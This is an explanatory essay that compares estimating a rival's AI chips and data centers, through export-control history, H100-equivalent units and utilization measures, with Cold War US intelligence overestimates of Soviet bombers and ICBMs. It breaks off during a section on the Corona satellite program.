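# Counting a rival's AI chips and data centers, compared with Cold War missile counts

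## How states count a rival's weapons and AI hardware

States that cannot inspect a rival's arsenal estimate its size from what they can see, intercept or buy. American intelligence agencies estimated Soviet bombers and missiles this way during the Cold War, and twice between 1954 and 1961 they forecast far more than the Soviet Union went on to build. Analysts now use similar methods to estimate a rival's hardware for artificial intelligence (AI). Large AI models depend on AI chips, which are processors designed for training (setting a model's internal numbers, or weights, by running it over huge amounts of data) and inference (running the finished model for users). The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. American officials deciding whether to tighten or loosen those restrictions need to know how many of these chips China has despite them,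 and what it could do with them.

### Who does the counting

Most public estimates come from a few organizations. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps datasets on chip sales, chip owners and data centers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells forecasts to the chip industry. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has estimated smuggling. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tries to estimate China's total computing power. These estimates draw on each other a good deal. ChinaTalk takes most of its figures for legal sales from Epoch AI and its 2024 smuggling figure from CNAS, while Epoch AI relies partly on SemiAnalysis for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Agreement between two published figures may therefore be weaker evidence than it appears.

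Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export controls, said in mid-2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, according to *Compute AI Bubble or Bottleneck*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis. Epoch AI now puts Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000. A gap that large need not change the policy on export controls. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argued for keeping the controls even though, to be cautious, it assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time. On that assumption, Huawei would still produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia, the dominant American designer.

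A count of China's AI chips matters most when someone proposes selling it more or fewer of them. In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a path to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. According to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee was about to take up a package of bills to limit chip sales to China.

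### Comparisons with missiles

Few writers have explicitly compared chip counting with missile counting, and those who have are mostly interested in treaties. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) treats the small number of factories that make near-cutting-edge chips as reassuring. If states truthfully reported every site, its machines and its output, secret production would be impossible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts an AI treaty and cites SALT I, the 1972 agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. It also assumes that intelligence agencies already know where the large data centers are. *Do We Have an AI Gap?*, a trade-press column, compares today's political alarm about Chinese AI with the missile gap, but it is more about rhetoric than chip counts.

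*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts 14.3 million AI chips for the United States at the end of 2025 and 4.6 million for China. It argues that these totals are the wrong measure because, as with nuclear deterrence, China does not need parity, only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up. CSIS calls counting whatever is easiest to count "legibility theater".

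The analogy is limited because a missile silo is large, fixed and has one use, while a chip is small, easy to resell and useful to a renter on another continent. Satellites are therefore less useful for counting chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that ordinary satellite photographs show construction, electrical substations and cooling equipment, but not the chips indoors or what they are used for.

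### What an AI chip consists of

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a disc of silicon, and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The share of dies that work is the yield. Large dies fail more often because defects are scattered across the wafer and a larger die is more likely to contain one. The logic die does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies, sits beside it. An interposer, a base with very dense wiring, connects the two, and the finished assembly is called the package.

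People use the word "chip" for both the die and the package, which can double a count. Nvidia's H100 package has one logic die, while its newer Blackwell packages have two. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped six million Blackwell processors outside China through October 2025, he was counting dies, so Epoch AI reads the figure as three million packages.

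### The export controls, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the arithmetic speed but had slower links. In October 2023 the department restricted those chips too by setting much stricter limits on arithmetic, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under them. In December 2024 the department restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Huawei had been getting from South Korean makers. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20. In January 2026 it began to consider licenses for the H200 case by case, but Epoch AI found that Nvidia had shipped none under the new licenses when its fiscal quarter ended that month.

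### From factory capacity to useful output

To estimate a rival's AI hardware, analysts have to work through five quantities: production capacity, units made, units delivered, units working and useful output. They usually have evidence for one or two of these and rely on assumptions for the rest.

Analysts measure factory capacity in wafer starts per month. To convert that into a number of chips, they need to know the yield, the number of dies in each chip, the supply of HBM, and the share of the factory that works on AI chips. When a company uses stockpiled parts, analysts can't reliably infer its output from factory capacity, or factory capacity from its output. Huawei built many of its recent chips from stockpiled foreign dies and memory, which may explain part of the gap between Kessler's figure of 200,000 and Epoch's 800,000. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* admitted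 that nobody on the panel knew how many Huawei dies came from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and how many from TSMC in Taiwan. If TSMC made more than people think, SMIC is weaker than Huawei's output suggests.

The number of chips a company makes can differ from the number it delivers. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, reported making 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and selling 117,436. Few companies publish such figures. To estimate Nvidia's sales, Epoch AI splits the company's quarterly revenue among chip models and divides by an estimated price for each. It puts the 2024 price of the H20 between $10,000 and $15,000, and the low price yields 50% more chips than the high one. Estimates of even lawful sales can differ widely. ChinaTalk counts about 237,500 A800s and H800s sold to China, while CSIS counts 790,000.

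A delivered chip may not be running. Nvidia records a sale when the chip reaches a customer, often a company that assembles servers, and Epoch AI notes that installation can then take weeks or months. Chips also wear out, typically after three to six years, according to Epoch. ChinaTalk does not subtract burnt-out chips from its total, which includes roughly 198,000 A100s that China bought between 2020 and October 2022. A company can also use chips it does not own, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* tracks the computing power that AI developers use separately from what they own.

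Errors in these assumptions compound. Suppose an analyst could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, up or down, at each of the four links between these five quantities. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined error is typically a factor of about 2.25. If the analyst errs in the same direction each time, perhaps out of caution, the combined error reaches a factor of about 5.

### The H100-equivalent

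Adding up chips of different strengths requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines by this sum:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Epoch chose 8-bit arithmetic, in which each number has eight binary digits, because it believes that developers now use this format widely for inference and that the major laboratories use it for training. It chose the H100 because that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

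ChinaTalk estimates that China bought 1,495,352 H20s before April 2025. An H20 can do about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100, so these chips equal 223,658 H100 equivalents (H100e). China's 116,423 H800s count as one H100e each, so their total is more than half that of the H20s, even though there are about thirteen times as many H20s.

That ranking is roughly right for training but can be badly wrong for inference, because Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed and left it ample memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read from its memory. The figures for the H100 and H200 below come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

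| Chip | H100e per chip | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Bandwidth relative to an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 1.19 |
| H100 | 1 | 3.35 | 1 |
| H200 | 1 | 4.8 | 1.43 |

A simplified calculation shows why bandwidth matters. Take a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for one user, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes from memory and perform about 140 billion operations. An H100 can do enough arithmetic for about 14,000 tokens a second, but it can read the weights from memory only about 48 times a second, compared with about 57 for the H20. The H20 is therefore faster for a single user, and most of the H100's arithmetic capacity goes unused.

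With many users at once, each reading of the weights serves all of them, and arithmetic speed starts to matter. In this example, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous users. That point shifts in real systems because each user's conversation also takes up memory bandwidth, while reading a long prompt takes a lot of arithmetic. ChinaTalk calls the H20 "arguably more powerful" than the H100 for serving models, and "arguably" seems right. Counted by bandwidth alone, China's H20s would equal about 1.8 million H100s, eight times the official-looking 224,000, though neither number is the true one.

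The export rules have the same weakness. They set limits in total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The H100e is nearly the same measure, so a chip that Nvidia designed to score low under the rules also scores low in the count. The H200 has the same logic die as the H100 but better memory, as the Institute for Progress (IFP) points out. It is therefore the stronger chip for inference, but it still counts as exactly one H100e.

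Even the arithmetic speed of Chinese chips is uncertain. Published figures for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Epoch AI found no published 8-bit figure for the later 910C, so it assumed double the 16-bit one. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, which probably lowers real performance. Epoch AI calls the H100e an "on-paper comparison". In November 2026 it published an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this measure, capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

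### Utilization and model FLOPs utilization

Two easily confused percentages separate a working chip's peak output from its useful output. One is utilization, the share of installed chips, or of their available hours, in use. When Epoch AI checked its count of chips at CoreWeave, an American cloud company, against the company's revenue, it assumed 80% utilization, meaning that customers rented the chips for 80% of the hours.

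For a training job, model FLOPs utilization (MFU) measures the share of the chips' peak computing speed used for the model's arithmetic during those hours. FLOPs are floating-point operations, the basic steps of that arithmetic.

MFU = (operations the model needs per token × tokens processed per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip)

A chip that is waiting for data from other chips still counts as in use, but the wait lowers its MFU. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, and the more there are, the more time they tend to spend waiting. MFU also depends on which peak speed is used to calculate it. A chip's 8-bit peak is usually about twice its 16-bit peak, so the same training run has about twice the MFU when measured against the 16-bit peak.

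Suppose two rival countries each have 10,000 H100e installed. The first keeps 80% of them in use at an MFU of 40% against the 8-bit peak, so it gets the useful arithmetic of 3,200 H100s running at that peak. The second keeps half in use at an MFU of 25% and gets the equivalent of 1,250. A count of installed chips would miss this difference.

A country with more AI chips does not necessarily have better models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), by Lennart Heim, predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, although the United States had far more chips and better ones. Heim expected the larger stock to matter more for economic transformation and long-run technological leadership than for a single model's test scores.

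## The bomber gap: judging aircraft output from factories, 1954 to 1958

In 1954 US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. By March 1956 they had raised that forecast to 400, and they expected another 300 propeller-driven heavy bombers. Many American officials came to believe that the Soviets were pulling ahead in building these bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons from one continent to another. This supposed lead became known as the bomber gap. But *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the CIA's own history of the episode, reports that the Soviets built fewer than 100 of the jet bomber, the M-4, which American analysts called the Bison.

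The agencies published their forecasts in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), formal joint judgments in which any agency could record a dissent. Several are now declassified, so readers can follow much, but not all, of the reasoning.

### Ten aircraft counted as 40

Western observers rarely saw Soviet weapons except at parades and air shows, where the Soviets controlled what they saw. At the 1955 Aviation Day display, the same ten Bison bombers apparently flew around the reviewing stand in different formations, and observers concluded that there were at least 20. Because some aircraft are normally grounded for repairs, analysts then reasoned that an air force that could fly 20 Bisons might own as many as 40.

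The observers reported twice the true number of Bisons, and the analysts then doubled that count. Doubling a count is reasonable if about half of a force flies on a typical day, but the ten Bisons were probably all that existed, and the Soviets had apparently made a special effort to get them into the air.

The CIA's history has some weaknesses. It relies partly on a 1986 book by Lawrence Freedman, and it dates the display to Aviation Day in one passage and May Day in another. It also traces years of overestimates to the display, but the agencies did not mention the display when they explained their bomber forecasts in 1956 and 1957.

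In January 1956 the agencies estimated that Soviet units had about 40 Bisons, which matches the top of the Aviation Day range. That was probably too high. Army intelligence later reported that the Soviets were building two or three Bisons a month, and at that rate a fleet of ten in July 1955 would have grown to fewer than 30 by January. The agencies still counted 40 in October 1956, and by then they may have been about right. So the display could have inflated the count by perhaps 10 or 20 aircraft. The forecasts were wrong by hundreds, mostly because the agencies expected production to increase sharply.

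### From floor space to aircraft per month

The Soviets built the Bison at Airframe Plant No. 23 in Fili, a few miles west of the Kremlin. The CIA estimated the floor space of Soviet aircraft plants in a series of studies, including *Estimated Floorspace of Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23* (1957). For Fili, CIA analysts started with German aerial photographs from September 1942. They measured about 2.1 million square feet of roof, then added 280,000 square feet for upper floors and 420,000 for three buildings finished since 1950. The total was 2.8 million square feet, including 190,000 for the final assembly hall.

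For anything newer than 1942, the analysts depended on German prisoners of war who had been at the plant and on photographs that observers took from the ground. In the CIA's *Photographic Intelligence Brief re Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23, Moscow, USSR* (1956), photo interpreters worked out the heights of five buildings from such photographs. Some of them included a Badger, a smaller Soviet bomber of known dimensions, which the interpreters used for scale.

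The CIA could not tell from any of this what was happening inside the factory. It had no current layout of the assembly hall and could not work out how aircraft moved through it. It guessed that two of the new buildings made parts for the Bison, largely because work on them had begun at about the same time as Bison production.

To turn floor space into monthly output, an analyst has to know how many aircraft fit in the hall, how long each one stays there and how many shifts the plant runs. The analyst also needs a learning curve, which describes how the labor per aircraft falls as workers build more of them. Ahern and Ritschel (2025) trace the idea to a 1936 study by T. P. Wright, who found that the average labor per aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. In American factories, the average worker's output rose from 1.05 pounds of airframe a day in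 July 1941 to 2.70 pounds three years later, according to a history of the US Army Air Forces on ibiblio, an online archive.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose eight bombers fit in the hall and each spends two months there when the plant runs one shift.

- With one shift, the plant finishes four bombers a month.
- A second shift of the same size halves the time each bomber spends in the hall, so the plant finishes eight a month.
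- Suppose labor per bomber also falls by 20% with each doubling of the total built. By the time the total has grown from 10 to 160, which is four doublings, each bomber takes about 41% as much labor as before. The same two shifts can now finish nearly 20 a month.

An analyst could therefore forecast four bombers a month or 20 from the same building. The learning step is also somewhat circular. Workers get faster by building aircraft, so an analyst who assumes that much learning has already assumed that the plant will build a lot of bombers.

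In the bomber sections of their 1956 and January 1957 estimates, the agencies gave aircraft totals but no calculation from floor space, and they did not state how many shifts or what learning rate they assumed. The Fili study came out after both estimates, so it can't have been their source, though the agencies may have had earlier work of the same kind. Their forecasts still imply a production rate. In the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956), the agencies expected the Soviets to have built about 700 Bisons by mid-1959 and to have 400 of them in operational units. If the Soviets had about 40 in January 1956, they would have had to build roughly 16 a month to reach 700 by then.

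### What the agencies assumed about Soviet plans

In the foreword to the 1956 CIA estimate, the agencies called their evidence "incomplete and sometimes even fragmentary" and said they had also relied on judgments about what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They believed those leaders would feel bound to improve their ability to strike the United States and, because missiles would not be ready to replace aircraft before 1959, would have to put substantial effort into long-range bombers. The agencies had also assumed that Soviet designers would follow the American path, from a copy of the B-29 to something like the B-36 and then a jet like the B-52.

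In January 1957 they went further. In the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (1957), they forecast 500 Bisons and 300 Bears, the propeller-driven heavy bomber, by mid-1960. They listed their evidence:

- The number of Soviet long-range bomber regiments had grown from 48 to 61 in nine months.
- The Soviets had been replacing their old piston-engined bombers with newer types.
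- The Soviets had developed the Bison and the Bear and begun to put them in units, which implied that they intended to build up a heavy bomber force.
- There were signs that they were working on refueling aircraft in flight.

None of these is a measurement of heavy bomber production. The agencies considered production only afterward, as a check. They judged that the Soviet aircraft industry could build this many bombers if it devoted more of its plants to them.

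Army intelligence dissented in a footnote. It pointed out that the Soviets would have to add more than 10 Bisons a month to reach 500, while the evidence showed production steady at two or three. They would also have to convert plants making other aircraft and run every factory at or near its maximum rate. The Army proposed a range of 180 to 500 Bisons instead. The low end is about what the Soviets would have had if they had kept building three a month. The State Department, the Navy and the Joint Staff, but not the Air Force, joined the Army in a separate warning that the Soviets might put less effort into heavy bombers than the estimate assumed.

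### What the U-2 photographed

The U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, first flew over the Soviet Union on July 4, 1956, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission*. *The CIA and the U-2 Program, 1954-1974* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1998) reports that U-2s made eight flights over the Soviet bloc between June 20 and July 10, five of them over the Soviet Union. One of these flights crossed Moscow in heavy cloud but photographed the Fili plant and Ramenskoye, where the Soviets tested their Bison bombers.

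The Air Force had claimed that the Soviets already had almost 100 Bisons. The U-2s photographed nine bomber bases, and the pictures showed no Bisons at any of them, according to the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)*. Pedlow and Welzenbach write that the pictures settled the argument over Soviet bomber strength.

This seems too strong. By March 1956 the agencies had counted about 25 home bases for Soviet long-range bombers, with an average of about 46 bombers each. At that average, 100 Bisons would have fit on two or three bases. If the U-2s had photographed nine of the 25 bases at random, the chance of missing every Bison would have been about 25% to 40%. The real evidence was better than this because the planners chose flights to look for Bisons, but it was still quite consistent with a force of 40.

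The photographs also could not show how many bombers the Soviets meant to have in 1960. Six months after the flights, the agencies issued the forecast of 500 Bisons, the highest figure in any of these estimates. Secrecy may also have slowed the correction. Pedlow and Welzenbach recount that the CIA hid the source of its new figures for Bison production when it began to circulate them in November 1956. In October 1957, over a year after a U-2 had flown over the Fili plant, CIA analysts were still measuring the plant from German wartime photographs, possibly because the U-2 pictures were too secret for a study with a lower classification.

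### How the agencies revised the forecast

The agencies changed their minds mainly because the bombers they expected had not appeared. In 1956 they had predicted about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears in Soviet units by mid-1957. The CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), written that May, put the numbers at probably 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. In it, the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the drafting of NIEs, agreed that this cast doubt on the forecast of 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960, but decided to wait for several more months of data before correcting it. The Board's counts came from observed deliveries, so the underlying figures were minimums, and there was inconclusive evidence that Bison production was at last increasing.

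The Board also noticed that the Soviets were still building Badgers at a high rate. The Badger was a medium bomber that could reach the United States only on a one-way mission. Between January and October 1956, the number of Badgers in Soviet long-range units had risen from 310 to 585, or about 30 a month, while the count of Bisons had stayed at 40. The Soviet aircraft industry clearly could build a lot of bombers, but it was building Badgers rather than Bisons.

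John Eisenhower, the president's son and aide, compared the next two annual estimates for the White House in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. In late 1957, the agencies forecast 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers for 1960, but the military disagreed even about this range. The Air Force insisted that the figures covered only bombers, so any tankers would be extra. The Army and the Joint Staff thought the figures were too high, and the Navy accepted only the bottom of the range.

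In May 1958 the CIA completed a 28-page review of Bison output at Fili, *Production of Bison Aircraft at Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23*. In that year's National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies cut their forecast for 1960 to between 100 and 200 bombers. They believed the Soviets had probably decided, within the past year or so, not to expand their bomber force quickly with existing models.

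| Estimate | Forecast for | Bisons | Bears | Both types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1956 | mid-1959 | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| January 1957 | mid-1960 | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Army dissent, January 1957 | mid-1960 | 180–500 | 240–300 | 420–800 |
| Late 1957, with tankers | 1960 | not separated | not separated | 400–600 |
| 1958, with tankers | 1960 | not separated | not separated | 100–200 |
| What the Soviets had | | fewer than 100 ever built | about 100 in service | fewer than about 200 |

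Even the figures for actual Soviet production are hard to reconcile. The CIA estimated that Fili was still making slightly fewer than two Bisons a month in 1960. Two a month from mid-1955 to the end of 1960 would come to about 130 aircraft, well above the total in the agency's history. Either production fell well below that rate in between, or one of the CIA's numbers is wrong.

The first explanation has some support. *Soviet Aircraft Production* (1959), a CIA briefing for the National Security Council, reported that heavy bomber production remained very low and suggested that the Soviets might be keeping the line open to preserve their skilled workforce and their ability to build more later. If so, they were paying for capacity they had no immediate plan to use.

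### Capacity as a ceiling

A factory's floor space, workforce and shifts limit its output, but how much it makes within that limit depends on what its owners want. The same is true of a chip factory and its wafer capacity. The agencies knew this, and in January 1957 they wrote that they were not estimating the most the Soviets could achieve with an all-out effort. But they had chosen a number to match what they thought the Soviets needed, then treated Soviet industry's ability to build that many as support for the forecast, although it could also have built only 50. The Army estimated that 500 Bisons was close to the limit, so in practice the agencies treated maximum output as the Soviet plan.

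The agencies' estimates can reasonably be defended. The agencies could not see inside the plants, and the United States needed years to build air defenses. Overestimating the bomber force would have wasted money, but preparing for 100 bombers and meeting 800 could have been catastrophic. The agencies also wrote these estimates for studies of how large a Soviet attack could be, and such studies should consider the worst case. American factories had expanded output very quickly only 15 years earlier. In 1956 the agencies warned that they could not say "with confidence" that the Soviets would have the forces described.

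This argument defends cautious planning better than it defends the forecast itself. In January 1957 the agencies wrote that the Soviets would "probably" have 500 Bisons, not just that they could. Overestimates also influenced what the United States bought. According to Time's *Defense Airplane Slowdown*, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson raised the B-52 production goal from 17 a month to 20 in 1956, amid alarm about Soviet output. The following year he said that US intelligence had overrated Soviet production, and he cut the goal to 15.

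The Army's range was a better estimate because it separated the observed production rate from what the factories might manage. But even its lower figure of 180 Bisons was nearly twice the number the Soviets ever built. An analyst who projects a rival's current output forward has to assume that the rival wants to keep building. The Soviets apparently never thought the Bison was a satisfactory aircraft, and by the late 1950s they had decided to concentrate on land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Analysts could not have learned either fact from better measurements of the Fili plant.

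## The missile gap: forecasts of Soviet ICBMs and the satellite count, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and on October 4 it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies spent the next four years forecasting how many ICBMs the Soviets would deploy. In February 1960 they expected the Soviets to have 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961, but the actual number was four. The supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap, but *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) concludes that the United States was ahead by 1961 and probably as early as 1959.

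The CIA has declassified and published the estimates of 1957 to 1959. The figures below for the 1960 and 1961 estimates, and for the missiles the Soviets actually had, come mostly from *Closing the Missile Gap*, a once-secret CIA history by Parkinson and Potter. The figures for actual Soviet missiles rest on later American analysis. The two CIA accounts differ slightly: one lists 36 launchers in 1962 and the other lists 38.

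### Six estimates in four years

The agencies wrote a special estimate on December 10, 1957, two months after Sputnik. They thought the Soviets would probably have up to 10 prototype ICBMs ready sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The Soviets could have 100 about a year later, and 500 within two or at most three years of the first ten, which meant between mid-1960 and mid-1962. The agencies explained in a footnote that they had arbitrarily defined 500 missiles as a "substantial" capability.

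In 1958 US intelligence analysts changed the date by which the Soviets could have their first ten ICBMs to 1959. They assumed the same pace of buildup as before, so the Soviets could have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The analysts admitted that they had no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs. They also warned in a footnote that the round numbers measured Soviet capacity and were not "an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles", though a hurried reader could easily have taken them for a forecast.

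The February 1960 estimate was a real forecast, and the first to use missiles on launchers as the main measure. The table shows what the agencies expected for two dates, but the figures for the first two estimates are what the Soviets could have had by mid-1961 on the agencies' schedule.

| Estimate | Agency | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIE 11-10-57, December 1957 | all | over 100, perhaps 500 | – |
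| NIE 11-5-58, 1958 | all | over 100, perhaps 500 | – |
| NIE 11-8-59, February 1960 | majority | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| NIE 11-8-60, August 1960 | CIA director | between 50 and 200 | 400 |
| | Air Force | about 200 | 700 |
| | Army and Navy | about 50 | 200 |
| NIE 11-8-61, June 1961 | majority | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| | State Department | 75–125 | 200–450 |
| | Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
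| | Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
| NIE 11-8/1-61, September 1961 | majority | 10–25 | – |
| What the Soviets had | | 4 | 91 |

In June 1961, the agencies' majority estimate of the current Soviet ICBM force was still at least 12 times the real number. Their longer-range forecasts were less wrong. The February 1960 range for mid-1963 was only four or five times the real number, because by then the Soviets were deploying a different and better missile.

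### How the agencies reached 140 to 200

The agencies had three kinds of evidence: test launches, Soviet boasts and their own judgment of Soviet industry.

US intelligence agencies could detect Soviet test flights and use them to roughly judge the program's pace. In November 1958, a panel of missile experts advising the CIA knew of 10 tests and expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, the Soviets had made only 15 more. It concluded that the program was moving at a "deliberate" pace, and the agencies dropped their earlier suspicion of a crash effort. But they took the continued testing as a sign that the Soviets would deploy the missile being tested, the SS-6.

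Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said in February 1959 that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs. Analysts had little to check such claims against, and by June a CIA paper had accepted as fact that mass production was under way, Parkinson and Potter report. In November Khrushchev said that one factory had made more than 250 of the missiles in a year, according to the CIA's history.

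The numbers themselves came from an imagined factory. In the February 1960 estimate, the agencies assumed that one large assembly plant was already running and would build up to 15 missiles a month. The rest was arithmetic:

- By mid-1961 the plant would have made 230 missiles.
- After allowing for tests, training and losses, 175 of them would be in military units.
- The Soviets would build launchers for roughly three-quarters of those, since the others would be under repair at any given time. This gave the low figure of 140.
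- If a second plant began deliveries six to nine months after the first, the total would rise to 350 missiles, with 270 in units and 200 on launchers.

The agencies also estimated how many missiles a Soviet planner would want, supposing that he hoped to destroy American bomber bases before the bombers could take off. To be at least 90% sure of severely damaging these bases and other unprotected targets, about 76 aiming points in all, he would need 225 missiles on launchers under the agencies' most favorable assumptions about missile performance and 470 under their least favorable, or about three to six per target. Attacking the hardened missile sites as well would take at least 480 missiles, and the agencies ruled out a force of that size because it would require a crash program. They judged that missiles from either one plant or two would be enough for the Soviets to deter an American attack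 and to strike first if they thought one was coming.

This forecast was more careful than the bomber forecasts, but it had a similar weakness. Its range of 140 to 200 allowed for either one factory or two, but not for the possibility that the Soviets would deploy hardly any of these missiles, which is what they did. The SS-6 was about twice the size of the American ICBMs of the time and burned supercold fuel that crews could not store on board. It flew reliably but was very hard to support in the field. The Soviets built four launchers for it and waited for its successor, the SS-7. They also used the SS-6 to launch spacecraft, so continued tests were weaker evidence of deployment than the agencies supposed.

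### Different forecasts from the same evidence

The Army and Navy thought the Soviets would have about 140 launchers in mid-1961. The State Department, the Air Force and the Joint Staff thought they would have closer to 200. The forecasts for that year differed only because the agencies disagreed about whether the Soviets would make the extra effort the larger program required.

The Air Force disagreed with the other agencies about the later years of the forecast. Its intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, argued in a footnote that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would not settle for a force that merely deterred the United States. He therefore expected 640 missiles on launchers by mid-1963. The other agencies agreed that Soviet industry could build that many, but disagreed with him about what Soviet leaders intended. None of the agencies had direct evidence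 of those intentions.

By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a single range, so they printed three programs on one chart, with 36 dissenting footnotes.

Bird and Bird attribute much of this to money. The armed services knew that estimates of Soviet weapons would affect their shares of the defense budget, and the highest figures came from the Air Force, the service most likely to gain from a large missile threat. The explanation also fits the Army and Navy, which had reasons not to want the budget to go to Air Force missiles. It does not explain why the State Department, which bought no missiles, gave a higher estimate than the majority in June 1961.

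The change of method also caused political trouble. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no missile gap. He explained that the agencies now looked at what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senators suspected that the administration had changed the method to make the gap disappear. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, told them that the lower numbers also reflected new evidence about the Soviet program. The senators and Dulles were both partly right, since the agencies had more test data but had also stopped estimating how fast the Soviets could reach 500 missiles.

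### Why nobody could find the missiles

Launch sites for early ICBMs were harder to hide than the missiles, which could be stored in a shed anywhere in the country. A site needed concrete, fuel storage, a railway line and crew housing, and took long enough to build that there were several chances to photograph it. Launchers were also a better measure of the danger, because American planners most feared the opening salvo, and missiles without launchers could not be part of it. A launcher count leaves out spare missiles and does not measure warheads or accuracy.

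The agencies weren't sure they could count launchers either. In February 1960 they thought the Soviets might fire ICBMs from railway cars, using little more than a concrete slab on a side track. Sites like that would have been hard to find. The SS-6 turned out to be too big and awkward to launch from such simple sites.

A large program should have been visible in other ways. The agencies calculated that to have 200 launchers by mid-1961, the Soviets would need to be building up to 100 at once in the second half of 1960. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, judged from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might take as many as 500,000 construction workers.

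The Air Force had its own long list of suspected sites and at first did not share the evidence behind it. After the other agencies demanded the list, a joint working group reviewed about 95 locations and reported in April 1960. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. It rated none of the others as probable, four as possible and 12 as undetermined, and doubted or rejected the rest. One of the four possible sites, Plesetsk in northern Russia, later proved to be real.

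The CIA's analysts took the lack of any sign of a huge construction effort as evidence that none was under way. The Air Force replied that they had not looked in enough places. This was a fair point in 1960, because U-2s had photographed the main test ranges but not most of the areas where the Soviets might put missiles, and President Eisenhower had stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy. On May 1, 1960, the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2 on its way to photograph Plesetsk, among other places. If he had succeeded, his photographs would probably have shown that the Soviets had deployed ICBMs, but they could not have shown that the Soviets had stopped at four launchers.

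A failed search is stronger evidence when it has covered more ground. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the Soviets have ten launch complexes or none. If cameras have covered a random tenth of the country and found nothing, they had a 35% chance of missing all ten complexes if those exist, so the analyst should put the chance of a large program at about 26%. If the cameras have covered half the country, the chance of missing all ten is about one in 1,000.

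Real searches are weaker than this because interpreters can overlook a site that appears in a photograph. If they recognize only half the complexes photographed, covering half the country leaves about a 5% chance of a large program. The calculation also assumes that the Soviets did not put their missiles in the areas not yet photographed, and anyone who believed they had could not be proved wrong until those areas were covered.

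### Corona and Penkovsky

Corona, the first American spy satellite program, returned its first usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. According to Bird and Bird, that mission produced more usable photography of the country than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, which limited their usefulness at first. A satellite photographed an ICBM site in December 1960, and analysts soon assessed Plesetsk as a possible base, but they did not firmly identify it until 1962.

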